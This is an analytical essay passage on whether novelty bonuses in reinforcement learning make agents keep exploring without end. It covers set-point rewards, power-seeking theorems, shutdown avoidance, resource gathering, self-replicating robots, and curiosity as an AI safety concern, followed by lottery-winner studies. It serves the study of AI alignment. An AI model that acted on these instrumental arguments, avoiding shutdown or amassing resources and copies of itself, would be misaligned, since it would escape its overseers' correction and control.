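d² < 1 − 0.01, so d < 0.995

With β = 0.1 the limit is the square root of 0.099, or about 0.31 degrees. A bonus one tenth the size therefore still allows almost a third of the deviation. To reduce the tolerated deviation by a factor of ten, the designer would have to make β a hundred times smaller.

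The robot becomes less tolerant of a cell as it gets to know it:

| The robot's next visit to the other cell is its | Tolerated deviation, β = 1 | Tolerated deviation, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.995 | 0.315 |
| 4th | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 100th | 0.30 | 0.095 |
| 2,500th | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| 10,000th | 0 | 0 |

As long as home is much more familiar than the other cell, it takes about 16 times as many visits to the other cell to halve the deviation the robot will tolerate there. Time spent at home, sitting at the set point, makes the robot more willing to leave. After four visits home, it will leave for an unseen cell up to 0.71 degrees off target, and after 100 visits, up to 0.95 degrees. In a one-step choice, it never accepts a deviation above √β.

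These numbers also limit how often the robot can leave. Even if home offered no bonus, the n-th visit to a cell would be worthwhile only if β/√n exceeded d², so the robot makes fewer than (β/d²)² visits to it. With β = 1, it makes fewer than 16 visits to a cell half a degree off target and fewer than 10,000 to one a tenth of a degree off. If the world is finite and only the home cell is at exactly 20 degrees, the robot eventually goes home and stays there, even though the count bonus never reaches zero.

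In an endless world, the result depends on whether new cells are off target. If the temperature changes by a tenth of a degree with each cell, only the nine nearest cells on either side are within the tolerated range, so the set point confines the robot as a wall would. But if the whole corridor is at 20 degrees, the penalty is zero everywhere and the robot walks forward forever.

### Planning several steps ahead

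A robot that plans ahead compares whole futures, so the deviation it accepts depends on what comes after the first step. It also depends on which version of the set-point reward the designer uses. Pihlakas's version penalizes the robot for every step it spends off target, while Keramati and Gutkin's penalizes it for moving away and gives it an equal reward for coming back. The two are identical in a one-step choice from the set point.

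The table gives the largest first deviation for which leaving beats staying at home, with β = 1 and γ = 0.99.

| What follows the step to an unseen cell | Penalty for each step off target | Reward for reducing the distance |
|---|---|---|
| The robot goes straight home | 0.995 | 9.95 |
| The robot goes home, but the deviation is permanent | 0.0995 | 0.995 |
| The robot reaches an endless series of new cells, all at 20 degrees | 9.95 | 99.5 |

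Planning makes the robot less willing to take a step that has lasting effects on its temperature. The penalty for a permanent deviation of d degrees is d² at every future step, which adds up to 100d², and a single bonus is small by comparison. Planning also makes the robot much more willing to take one uncomfortable step that leads to many new places. An endless series of new cells is worth nearly 100, so the robot will cross a cell almost 10 degrees off target to reach it, while a robot that looked only one step ahead would turn back.

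The right-hand column is larger throughout because of the factor 1 − γ in Keramati and Gutkin's result. The robot loses d² on the way out and regains 0.99d² one step later, so the round trip reduces its reward by only 0.01d². As γ approaches 1, this loss approaches zero, and any positive gain in bonus justifies any detour that ends back at the set point. Keramati and Gutkin's proof that reward seeking keeps the body stable therefore doesn't apply once a designer adds a novelty bonus, even though the set-point part of the reward is unchanged.

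In a finite world, the robot still eventually stops leaving the set point under the penalty. As we saw for the bonus alone, it can collect only finitely many bonuses above any given size. Once the remaining bonuses are small enough, no trip can earn enough to offset the penalty for even its first step off target.

### A target that stays fixed and a target that drifts

The robot's ideal temperature in this example stays at 20 degrees, even after a million steps, and only its behaviour around that temperature keeps changing. In much of what people mean by a hedonic treadmill, by contrast, the standard itself rises, so what used to be enough no longer is.

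To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant T to the reward for very tasty food. With squared distance, this has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the amount of nutrition in a portion. In their simulation, agents that started 50 units short and could eat only ordinary food settled at the set point, while agents with the tasty version settled above it and ate more in total.

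A novelty bonus for an unfamiliar food would also add a term that doesn't depend on hunger, but the bonus would shrink with each portion. With K = 1 and β = 1, the first portion's bonus would have the same effect as raising the set point by 0.5, and the hundredth's would have the same effect as raising it by only 0.05. An agent that kept eating the same food would return to its original level, so it would need a steady supply of new foods to keep overeating.

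A drifting set point is a variable in the model. *[Social] Allostasis* (2025) simulates animals that need energy and company, with set points that start at 0.7 and 0.8 respectively. Signals modelled on the hormones cortisol and oxytocin can shift these set points in response to the surroundings. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that a set point that adapts to experience could explain drug tolerance, and with it addiction and obesity, but they keep the set point fixed and leave this idea for future work.

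One could tell the two mechanisms apart by taking away everything new. A robot with a novelty bonus and a fixed target of 20 degrees would drift back to 20 as its surroundings became familiar. A robot whose target had moved to 23 degrees would go to 23 and keep itself there, however familiar the place was. In ordinary surroundings both robots might keep leaving a comfortable cell, so that behavior alone doesn't show that an agent's target has risen.

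### Does a small bonus only break ties?

A designer might answer that this is harmless if β is small, because the task reward would determine every choice that matters and the bonus would only affect choices between options that are equally good for the task.

The calculations support this for some worlds. In a room of 100 cells where every cell but home is half a degree off target, a one-step robot with β = 1 makes fewer than 1,600 visits away from home in its life. If the designer multiplies the penalty for being off target by 100, it makes none. A penalty proportional to the distance from the target, rather than its square, is stricter for small deviations. With β = 0.01, the robot tolerates about 0.01 degrees under that penalty but about 0.1 under the squared one. Penalizing every move also helps. Any move penalty above β keeps a one-step robot at home, and a smaller one limits its trips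 in a finite room.

But a steep penalty has no effect when the options are tied. In the endless corridor at 20 degrees, a robot walks forward forever whether β is one millionth or 1, because nothing in the reward opposes the bonus. (In practice, a learning algorithm's own errors might obscure the smaller bonus.) The set point fixes only the robot's temperature, so two states can satisfy it equally well and still be very different for the people who live in the building.

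Caron and colleagues note that an intrinsic reward changes the original decision problem, and they allow its weight to shrink over time. But as long as the weight is positive, an exact maximiser breaks every tie in favour of the less familiar state. The designer can't make the weight arbitrarily small from the start, because the bonus must be large enough to make the agent explore. In *What You Think is What You See* (2026), which trains agents that combine vision and language, a weight of 0.5 distracted the agent, while a weight that was too low didn't push it enough to get past obstacles to exploration.

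Irreversible acts are a more serious problem for the tie-breaking argument, since a bonus is largest the first time. Even a bonus that soon fades to nothing gives the agent a reason to try every action once, and a single try may do permanent damage. The set-point penalty counts that damage only if it affects x. Christov-Moore and colleagues propose to measure how irreversible a change is by the time and energy needed to undo it. Taking the lid off a glass jar would score low, and smashing the jar would score high. A designer could penalize the agent in proportion to this measure. This penalty would have to exceed the total of the novelty bonuses the act makes available, which for an agent that plans ahead may be far more than one bonus.

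So a small bonus is close to harmless if the agent can reach few states, seeking novelty moves it off target, and the reward penalizes actions it cannot undo. If many unvisited states satisfy the target, β affects how much the agent will give up for novelty, but not whether it keeps seeking novelty.

### What simulations have tested

There appears to be no simulation from 2025 or 2026 that adds a count bonus to a fixed set-point reward and measures whether the agent comes to rest. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a review, calls homeostatic and intrinsic rewards complementary and suggests that intrinsic rewards could improve exploration under homeostatic ones, but it describes no experiment that combines them. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) is a research agenda without results. It plans a world where limited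 resources prevent an agent from keeping up otherwise stable habits, to see whether this corrects known failures of intrinsic rewards.

In the closest experiment, novelty satisfies a need instead of earning a separate bonus. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trains agents in small grid worlds where they must, for example, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the task reward, the agent has three needs: to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows at every step, and the agent's reward from them is the drop in the sum of their squares. A view the agent has not yet seen in the current episode lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Ignoring growth, the first such view gives a reward of 0.09. When the need is down to 0.1, a new view gives only 0.01, and when it is zero, a new view gives nothing.

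An agent can get enough novelty here, which it can't with a count bonus. Pihlakas similarly writes that a human need for novelty may be satisfied for a day and return the next. In Metoyer's version, the total reward an agent can collect in an episode is at most the drive it started with, 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Adding a count bonus would remove that limit.

Metoyer also compares the need to explore, on its own, with an ordinary episodic count bonus. In the key-and-door task, 17 of 20 training runs with the count bonus learned to reach the goal. With the need to explore, 11 of 20 did so when the need grew slowly and none when it grew four times as fast. The need that can be satisfied was therefore less effective at encouraging exploration. The cap on reward may not be the reason, because a growing need also gives the agent negative rewards while it searches. Each episode ends when the agent reaches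 the goal, so the comparison can't show what either agent would do afterward.

In another experiment, Metoyer gave agents with all three needs an extra action that reset the needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 runs learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without the action. The agents kept their average drive between about 0.02 and 0.04, so they were almost fully satisfied by the standard of the set point, but they kept choosing among their seven actions almost at random for more than 600 steps per episode. Metoyer shows that an agent could have earned a higher total reward by resetting its needs once or twice and still solving the task, but the learning algorithm failed to find that policy. Pihlakas reports a different failure in language models that had to keep a quantity near a target. They often managed this for many steps, then began to push the quantity up without limit. Neither experiment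 included a count bonus, and in both the agents failed to settle at a target that was clear from the reward or the instructions.

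## From seeking novelty to survival and resources: the theoretical arguments

An agent that never comes to rest does not necessarily gather resources. The argument that it will starts with an agent that has exhausted the novelty of nearby states and must go somewhere new to earn its next bonus. It needs whatever the trip requires, such as fuel or a tool, and it must still be working when it arrives. If it plans ahead and can predict all this, it will value both survival and those resources, although neither earns reward directly.

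The argument holds only if the agent knows, or has learned, that certain actions lead to unfamiliar states, and if its discount factor is high enough for the delayed bonus to outweigh what it gives up to get there.

### A key and 1,000 unseen cells

Suppose a robot gets a first-visit bonus of 1 for each new cell and has already visited every cell in its room. Behind a locked door are 1,000 cells it has never seen. Fetching the key and opening the door takes 20 steps without reward, and after that the robot enters one new cell per step. The trip is worth

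γ²⁰ × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹⁹⁹) = γ²⁰ × (1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this is 0.818 times just under 100, or about 82. With γ = 0.9, it is 0.122 times 10, or about 1.2. Staying in the room is worth zero, so the robot fetches the key in both cases.

Now suppose the room also gives a task reward of r per step, which the robot loses while it is away. The loss over the whole trip is worth almost exactly r/(1 − γ), so the trip is worthwhile only if r is less than about γ²⁰. This limit is 0.82 for the patient robot and 0.12 for the impatient one, so a task reward about an eighth the size of a novelty bonus is enough to keep the impatient robot at home.

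A fading bonus at home works like a shrinking task reward. With the count bonus and β = 1, the patient robot leaves as soon as it has seen each cell once, because a second visit gives only 0.71. The impatient robot keeps circling the room until it has visited each cell about 67 times, when the bonus for another visit drops below 0.12. If the room gave a steady reward of 1 per step, neither robot would leave.

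So fading explains why the robot doesn't stay in a familiar room, but it doesn't make the key valuable. If the robot had no novelty bonus and instead got a task reward of 1 for each coin it picked up, 1,000 coins behind the door would give the key the same value.

### What survival is worth

Suppose a shortcut to the key saves 10 of the 20 steps but destroys the robot with probability q. The robot takes it if γ¹⁰(1 − q) > γ²⁰, that is, if q < 1 − γ¹⁰. Both robots value survival, but the patient one accepts a risk of up to 9.6 per cent and the impatient one a risk of up to 65 per cent.

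Survival is also worth only as much as the reward still to come. A robot that has used up its first-visit bonuses and has no door to open loses nothing if someone switches it off. A pit that would destroy the robot is a state it has never entered, so if the designer's formula gives a bonus for that state too, jumping in is worth 1 immediately. The impatient robot would still choose to fetch the key, which is worth 1.2. But if fetching the key took 22 steps instead of 20, the trip would be worth only 0.98, and the robot would jump.

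Under the count bonus, the patient robot could eventually do the same in a closed room of 100 cells. Once it has visited every cell more than 10,000 times, all its future bonuses together are worth less than 1. An agent with just a novelty bonus is therefore cautious only while it has enough safe novelty ahead of it. A task reward that continued for as long as the robot survived would give it a lasting reason to avoid the pit.

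### How much the agent gathers

The key example justifies gathering only what the robot needs to reach new cells. Picking up a second key that opened nothing would just delay the robot, so it would leave that key behind.

The same is true when the robot needs supplies repeatedly. If each move on an endless floor uses one unit of charge and every tenth cell has a battery of ten units, the robot can walk forever, and use an unlimited amount of charge in total, without ever storing more than ten units.

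Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to hold a reserve. Suppose it gets only one attempt at the door and doesn't know how many keys it needs. With g keys, the probability of failure is 0.9ᵍ, and each key takes one step to gather. Each extra key makes success more likely but delays the reward, so the robot should choose g to maximise

γᵍ × (1 − 0.9ᵍ)

The best number is 7 with γ = 0.9, 23 with γ = 0.99 and 44 with γ = 0.999. A more patient robot builds a larger reserve, but even a very patient one stops at a finite number.

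The amount of resources an agent gathers can grow without end only if the supply of new states is unlimited and more resources keep giving access to more of them. One way this can happen is if each door requires more keys than the last. If the first door uses up one key, the second uses two, and the n-th uses n, a robot with no other reward gathers more keys for each successive door and never stops. A competing reward can make it stop. If staying put gives a task reward of 0.01 per step, the patient robot opens 22 doors and the impatient one only two, because the next set of keys would take too long to gather.

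Resources can also speed up the supply of novelty. A single robot that enters one cell per step can receive a bonus of at most 1 per step, however many batteries it has. Suppose it can build a second robot in 20 steps, and its reward counts the new cells that both of them find. With γ = 0.99, the first robot gives up bonuses worth about 18 during construction and gains future bonuses worth about 82. It therefore builds the second robot, and the two have the same reason to build more, for as long as materials and new cells last. With γ = 0.9, it would give up about 8.8 and gain only about 1.2, so it explores alone. Endless acquisition thus depends on a patient agent, an unlimited supply of novelty and a reward that grows with the agent's resources, none of which follows from the fading of the bonus alone.

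### Power-seeking for most reward functions

The key example is about one reward in one small world. Turner, a researcher on AI safety, and his co-authors looked for a result that would hold for most rewards in many worlds. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

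power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function and V*(s) is the highest value any policy can achieve from state s under R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the reward for the state it is already in, and the factor in front turns the total into a reward per step. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay in a state or move permanently to one other state, the first state's power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

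To say what is optimal for "most" reward functions, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and reassign its values to the states in every possible way. Suppose the left branch of a fork leads to shutdown, the right branch leads to a choice of two rooms, and the agent stays forever wherever it ends up. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these three places. In four of them, the best reward is in one of the rooms, so a patient agent goes right. With 1,000 rooms, it would go right in 1,000 of every 1,001 cases.

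Their general theorem applies to agents that maximise their average reward per step, and it compares the loops of states that an agent can stay in over the long run. If one branch offers a copy of every loop on another branch, plus some more, the larger set is optimal for more reward functions. Shutdown keeps the agent in a single state, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost reaches one final screen, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of loops. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even ones that look nothing like the game's score.

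Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources when γ is close to 1, at the expense of other agents. The action that leads to more power is not always the better choice, because moving to a position with more options can lengthen the route to the agent's goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small environment where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. With rewards drawn at random as before, the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3.

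### Does a fading reward meet the conditions?

The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states, each with a fixed reward, and that the agent observes them fully and acts optimally. Turner and colleagues mention intrinsic motivation as something an outsider may not know about an agent's reward function. They also remark that avoiding death in Atari games helps an agent complete the game and satisfy its curiosity. But a novelty bonus violates the fixed-reward assumption, because the same cell gives a different reward on each visit.

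A designer can repair this by adding the visit record to the state. For the first-visit bonus on 25 cells, the record only needs to list which cells the robot has entered, which makes fewer than a billion states. The theorem then applies formally, but we learn little from it about this robot. Once the robot has seen all 25 cells it earns nothing more, so its average reward over an unlimited future is zero under every policy, and shutdown ties with every alternative. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes what most reward functions favour and allows for exceptions.

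With the count bonus, the enlarged state never recurs, so there are infinitely many states and no loops to compare. An endless floor also breaks the finiteness assumption under either bonus.

Turner and colleagues have another result for discount factors below 1, which requires a stricter symmetry between the branches. Even where that symmetry holds, the result concerns most reassignments of the rewards. Once the designer adds the visit record, nearly all of these assign rewards to arbitrary combinations of cell and record, and few resemble a novelty bonus. In his introduction to the work, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner warns that it describes a regularity across goals and isn't a guide to when readers should seek power for their own goals.

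For a novelty bonus, a much simpler argument gives a firmer conclusion. If a robot is given a key without losing any time or reward, it can still follow every policy it could follow before, so the key cannot lower the value of its best policy. If the key also lets the robot reach a new cell it couldn't otherwise reach, it may raise that value. This holds for this particular reward and doesn't depend on a claim about "most" reward functions. The argument doesn't cover a key that takes time or reward to get, which is why the 20 steps and the discount factor matter.

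Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines what such theorems imply about the danger from AI. He describes the underlying thesis roughly as the claim that a wide variety of agents will find power conducive to their goals and hence pursue it. The step from finding power conducive to pursuing it needs a further premise about what the agent must give up to get it. If the impatient robot earned a task reward of 0.5 per step at home, the key would still open 1,000 new cells, but the robot wouldn't fetch it.

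In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli extended the result beyond optimal behaviour to other ways of making decisions, including choices that an agent learns from experience in a world it can only partly observe. The extension requires the decision rule to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. The extended result is still a tendency across many settings, so it doesn't settle the case of the novelty bonus either.

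### Agents that must try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) reach a very different result for agents in worlds that contain permanent traps. Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes such worlds by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake.

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy approaches the best value possible from its current position, with probability 1, in every world a computer could simulate. An agent that falls into a pit from which no policy can recover still meets this standard, because it is doing as well as any policy could from there.

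Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any given event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause it or eventually stop having recurring opportunities to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually destroyed or "incapacitated", their word for losing access to the means of destruction. They assume that the real world contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum possible.

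The central step of the proof is a lemma that the agent must try everything. Suppose a lever has done nothing useful in a thousand pulls and the agent decides never to pull it again. A computer could simulate a world that is identical to the real one so far, but where the next pull would bring the maximum reward from then on. In that world, an agent that never pulled the lever again would fall short of the best possible value, which would break the guarantee. So the agent must pull the lever infinitely many times, and by the same reasoning it must repeat every computable course of action that it keeps having the opportunity to try.

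If each pull destroys the agent with a probability of one in a thousand, its chance of surviving 1,000 pulls is about 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is about 0.005 per cent. It doesn't help that the agent explores less and less often. If it pulls the lever at step t with probability 1/t, independently each time, the probability falls to zero but the expected number of pulls has no limit. Cohen and colleagues discuss three existing agents with guarantees of this kind, one of which is the agent we met earlier whose exploration probability falls to zero. They conclude that all three end up destroyed or incapacitated. (Two of the three meet only a weaker standard, which requires near-optimal performance on average over time. For these, the theorem guarantees that destruction either happens or stops being accessible at a steady rate.)

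### Why one argument predicts caution and the other recklessness

The robot with the key also looks for new states, but it would leave a lever like this alone if it knew the risk and had an endless corridor ahead, because the next new cell gives the same bonus as the first pull without the danger. This robot differs from the agent in the theorem in two assumptions.

The first is about what the agent believes. The robot weighs each possibility by its probability, whereas the theorem's guarantee covers every computable world, however improbable. Cohen and colleagues show how much this matters with an agent that has two buttons and maximises its expected reward with a discount factor of 0.9. The safe button always gives 1/2. The other gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second button giving 0 forever and divides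 the rest among the possible starting times, with 1/4 on the first step.

On a scale where a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1, always pressing the safe button is worth 0.5. Trying the other button once at the start is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so the agent should experiment. Suppose it tries the button again at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the button never pays is now 102/103, and one more attempt is worth at most about 0.455. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore stops experimenting, although it can never rule out that the next press would have paid forever. It gives up the guarantee of eventual optimality in every world, and in return avoids any danger that further experiments might bring.

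The second assumption is about what counts as a loss. In the key example, the robot loses all its remaining bonuses if it is destroyed. The asymptotic guarantee doesn't account for what the agent has already lost, because it compares the agent only with the best policy from wherever it has ended up.

A novelty bonus alone doesn't put an agent in the class the theorem covers. Cohen and colleagues note that methods like upper confidence bounds, including those that add a count bonus to value estimates, have no obvious extension to worlds without a finite set of states. A count-bonus agent may learn that all pits are alike and avoid new ones. But it could be reckless if it learned about pits only by falling into them, or if it treated each pit as entirely new and couldn't predict what would happen.

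The two arguments can also be compatible. A robot with so many safeguards around itself that none of its actions could destroy it would also satisfy the theorem, because its destruction would have become inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation because an advanced agent in the real world would normally have to lose a lot of its ability before it became unable to destroy itself. They allow that destruction might also become inaccessible for unusual reasons that don't involve such a loss.

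They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next actions. If Mentee doesn't look further and further ahead over time, its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. In a simple simulated world with a trap and a weak mentor, it did better than both its mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. The design's safety depends on the mentor avoiding the traps. Mentee's exploration depends on the information it expects to gain for the task, so it has no separate reward that could persist after it stops being useful.

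### Curiosity as a drive and as a means

AI safety researchers disagree about whether advanced AI systems will have something like a novelty bonus. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI systems built like the human brain might behave, thinks they probably will. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he lists an innate curiosity drive as plausibly essential for general intelligence. He considers kindness to one's friends, by contrast, a part of human nature that an intelligent system could do without.

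Byrnes therefore thinks curiosity helps capability but hurts alignment (getting an AI to want what its designers want). An AI that values its own curiosity may sacrifice things people care about to satisfy it. He imagines an AI that should rescue him from a burning house but is also curious about how people behave when they are on fire. In the earlier equation, i can outweigh e. Later, in *we need a field of reward function design*, he argues that the wrong reward function would leave a powerful reinforcement learning agent callously indifferent to whether people live or die. He includes curiosity among many ideas that researchers should study, and says that no one yet knows the right reward function.

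Byrnes thinks the drive is probably essential early in training, but suspects that designers could switch it off once the system was intelligent enough to see when information would be useful. People, for example, will read a very boring book because they need the information in it. Similarly, a chess program doesn't need a special reward for protecting its queen if it can work out that losing the queen usually loses the game.

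Nate Soares, another writer on AI safety, makes a similar distinction in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. An AI that achieves difficult goals probably has to notice what surprises it and investigate until it understands, but it may do so only because the knowledge is useful, without enjoying discovery or having a drive like ours. He says the same about survival. A machine that fetches coffee can avoid walking in front of a truck without fearing death, because it couldn't deliver the coffee if it were hit. Soares also rejects the hope that a curious AI would keep people around because they are interesting, since he thinks it could satisfy its curiosity more efficiently in other ways.

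This matters for the treadmill hypothesis because an agent that explores only as a means to a goal stops when more information is no longer worth the effort of gathering it. A system of the kind Soares describes, with a task it could finish and be certain of having finished, would have no reason to keep exploring, but a novelty bonus might give it one.

One reply to Soares is that designers may not be able to build such a system without first building a curious one. A superintelligent planner might work out when to explore, but a system has to become a good planner first, and a curiosity drive is an effective way to improve it through free play. Byrnes suggests removing the drive later, which would answer this objection if the system hadn't already come to value exploration for its own sake.

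Another reply goes further than Soares and suggests that systems may not even need curious behaviour. Many copies of an AI can share what they learn, so each copy could pursue one hypothesis until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the shared model would learn from the result. This also weakens the argument for survival. In the key example, a robot that is destroyed loses all its future bonuses, but for a group of copies, losing one may be worthwhile if the experiment is useful. We would then expect the system to protect the shared model and the supply of robots much more carefully than any individual robot.

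### Intrinsic motivation as the main objective

Byrnes and Soares both start from an AI that has some other goal. In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, a review of theories from neuroscience and machine learning, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) instead treat intrinsic motivation as the one permanent objective of behaviour, and food and water as means to it. In their account, thirst is a temporary drive, and walking to a particular well is a temporary goal that ends when the animal has drunk. They argue that a single top-level objective also avoids an infinite regress, in which every goal would need a further goal to explain it.

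Their main example rewards variety in what the agent does and what happens next. The value of a state is the expected sum, over all future steps t, of

γᵗ × [entropy of the agent's choice of action + α × entropy of the next state]

where α sets the weight of the second term. Entropy here measures how unpredictable each of these is. If α is zero and a robot chooses at random among four moves, it earns the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39, at every step. A robot with an empty battery has only one option, to stay where it is, and earns nothing.

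Survival and fuel become valuable as they did in the key example. Suppose the battery lasts 20 more steps and the charger is exactly 20 steps away by the only direct path. The robot has no freedom of choice on the way, so it earns no reward until it arrives, but after that it can wander indefinitely. With γ = 0.99, going to the charger is worth about 113, and wandering until the battery dies is worth about 25. With γ = 0.9, the values are about 1.7 and 12, so the robot lets its battery run out.

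This reward doesn't fade with familiarity. The robot can wander around the same 25 cells forever and earn 1.39 at every step, so it never rests but finds nothing new. Similarly, in the review's thought experiment, a gambler with this objective who found a roulette wheel with a vast number of possible bets would play it forever. Moreno-Bote and colleagues call such behaviour open-ended because it is varied, whereas the treadmill hypothesis requires the agent to keep leaving what it knows.

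They support their view with experiments in which rats preferred exploring mazes to staying in a home cage with free food. A novelty bonus would also explain that preference, so the experiments don't favour one theory of intrinsic motivation over another. Their theory also doesn't predict hoarding in general. An animal that drinks so that it can keep exploring has no reason to collect more water than it will need, unless water may be scarce later or a larger supply would let it go further.

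## The hedonic treadmill in people and in simulated agents

The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell introduced the term "hedonic treadmill" in 1971. They argued that people judge what they have against what they are used to, so an improvement soon feels normal and they need new stimulation to keep the same level of pleasure. This is a claim about both feelings and behaviour, and the best-known studies measure the feelings.

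### What lottery winners report

Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery winners and accident victims*, compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 controls who hadn't won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. They expected habituation to gradually reduce the pleasure of whatever the money bought, and contrast with the thrill of winning to make ordinary pleasures seem dull. The winners were no happier than the controls and took significantly less pleasure in everyday events.

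This became the standard evidence for the treadmill, but it is weak. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Brickman et al. (1978)*, the winners had each won at least $50,000 in the Illinois State Lottery, and 48 per cent of those selected didn't take part. With two groups of 22, the average answers had to differ by about 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) to be statistically significant by the usual test. The researchers also compared different people at one time, so they couldn't observe anyone's happiness rise and then fall back.

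A much larger study, however, found a lasting effect on one measure, life satisfaction. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. They compared players only within groups where chance alone had decided the size of the prize, and they published their analysis plan before seeing the answers. Each $100,000 won, after tax, raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, and they found no sign that the effect shrank over time. If the effect is proportional to the prize, a million dollars would add about 0.37 standard deviations, which the 1978 study could easily have missed.

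On happiness and mental health, however, Lindqvist and colleagues found smaller effects that they couldn't distinguish from zero. The treadmill predicts this, but we would see the same result if money had never made these people happier. Nobody surveyed them during the first five years, so the data can't separate the two explanations. Some of the gain in life satisfaction may also have faded before the survey began.

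Lykken and Tellegen made a much stronger version of the original claim. According to *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data*, they concluded that adaptation is quick, complete and inevitable, and that genes and personality account for nearly all lasting differences in well-being. Diener, Lucas and others later found that happiness is fairly stable but can still change a lot, and permanently. Unemployment may be one cause of such a change. In *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction*, Richter, Brähler and colleagues (2020) report a lasting effect from a study that followed East Germans over 20 years.

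*Association Between Lottery Prize Size and Self-reported Health Habits* summarises evidence that the Swedish winners worked somewhat less and spent their winnings, but that both changes were modest and spread evenly over a long time. We wouldn't expect this if each gain made people want the next one more. It is only weak evidence against the treadmill, though, because a winner whose tastes were becoming more expensive could have paid for them out of the prize for years.

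On some measures, people seem to adapt partly to some changes. The stronger claim that everyone always returns to the same baseline is probably false.

### The count bonus as adaptation

We can write the count bonus as a pleasure that adaptation wears away:

β/√N(s) = β − β(1 − 1/√N(s))

The first term is the same in every state and on every visit. The second, the adaptation term, starts at zero and approaches β as visits increase.

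Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which action is best. So if we drop the constant from the novelty bonus, leaving only a penalty for familiarity, a robot would still follow the same paths.

That only holds if the robot can't end the run. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, a robot that has visited every cell of a closed room 10,000 times has future bonuses with a discounted total of only about 1. If it received penalties instead, the total would be about −99. Given an off switch, only the robot with the penalty would press it.

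The analogy between people and agents with a count bonus fails because they adapt to different things. The bonus fades separately for each state, so a million visits to one cell do not reduce the bonus for visiting another. People on the hedonic treadmill are thought to have a general baseline, so a lottery winner gets used to being rich, whatever the money buys. The contrast effect is even less like a count bonus, because one very good event makes unrelated pleasures less enjoyable.

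Suppose we also gave the robot a general baseline by subtracting b, the average of its recent bonuses, from each new bonus. As it walked down an endless corridor, b would rise to β, and the robot's net reward would fall to zero and stay there however far it went. This is the treadmill that Brickman and Campbell described. Under the ordinary count bonus, the robot's reward in the corridor never returns to a baseline.

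The general baseline also gives the robot no new reason to move. At any moment it lowers the rewards for staying and leaving by the same amount, so the better option stays better. (A robot that planned ahead might still save its best rewards for last to keep its baseline low.) Adaptation to a particular state, by contrast, favours leaving. If human adaptation is mostly general, it doesn't by itself explain why people would keep seeking new things. Part of the explanation may be how agents learn.

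### Agents with expectations and aspirations

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why evolution would give people standards that make them dissatisfied. They built agents whose reward at each step is

w₁·r + w₂·(r − Q(s,a)) + w₃·(r − ρ)

Here r is the task reward, called the objective reward in the paper. Q(s,a) is the agent's current estimate of the total discounted reward it will get from taking action a in state s. The second term is therefore what the agent receives minus what it has come to expect from that action, and it adapts as the estimate changes. In the third term, ρ is the aspiration level, a single standard that applies everywhere. The designer chooses ρ and the three weights, which lie between 0 and 1.

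The agents learn by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state. After every step the agent adjusts the relevant estimate by a fraction α, the learning rate, of its prediction error:

reward received + γ·(best estimate in the next state) − Q(s,a)

All estimates start at zero. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

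Their main world is a seven-by-seven grid with some internal walls. One cell contains food, which gives a task reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there. Two contain poison, which subtracts 1, and two are sinkholes that are very hard to leave. The best route from the start to the food takes 12 steps on average. Actions go wrong one time in ten, so even an agent that knew the way couldn't collect food at every step. Dubey and colleagues searched 1,330 combinations of weights and many aspiration levels and learning rates, then kept the best agent of each type. The table gives the average task reward over 100 versions of the world, with lifetimes of 2,500 steps when the food stays put and 5,000 when it moves.

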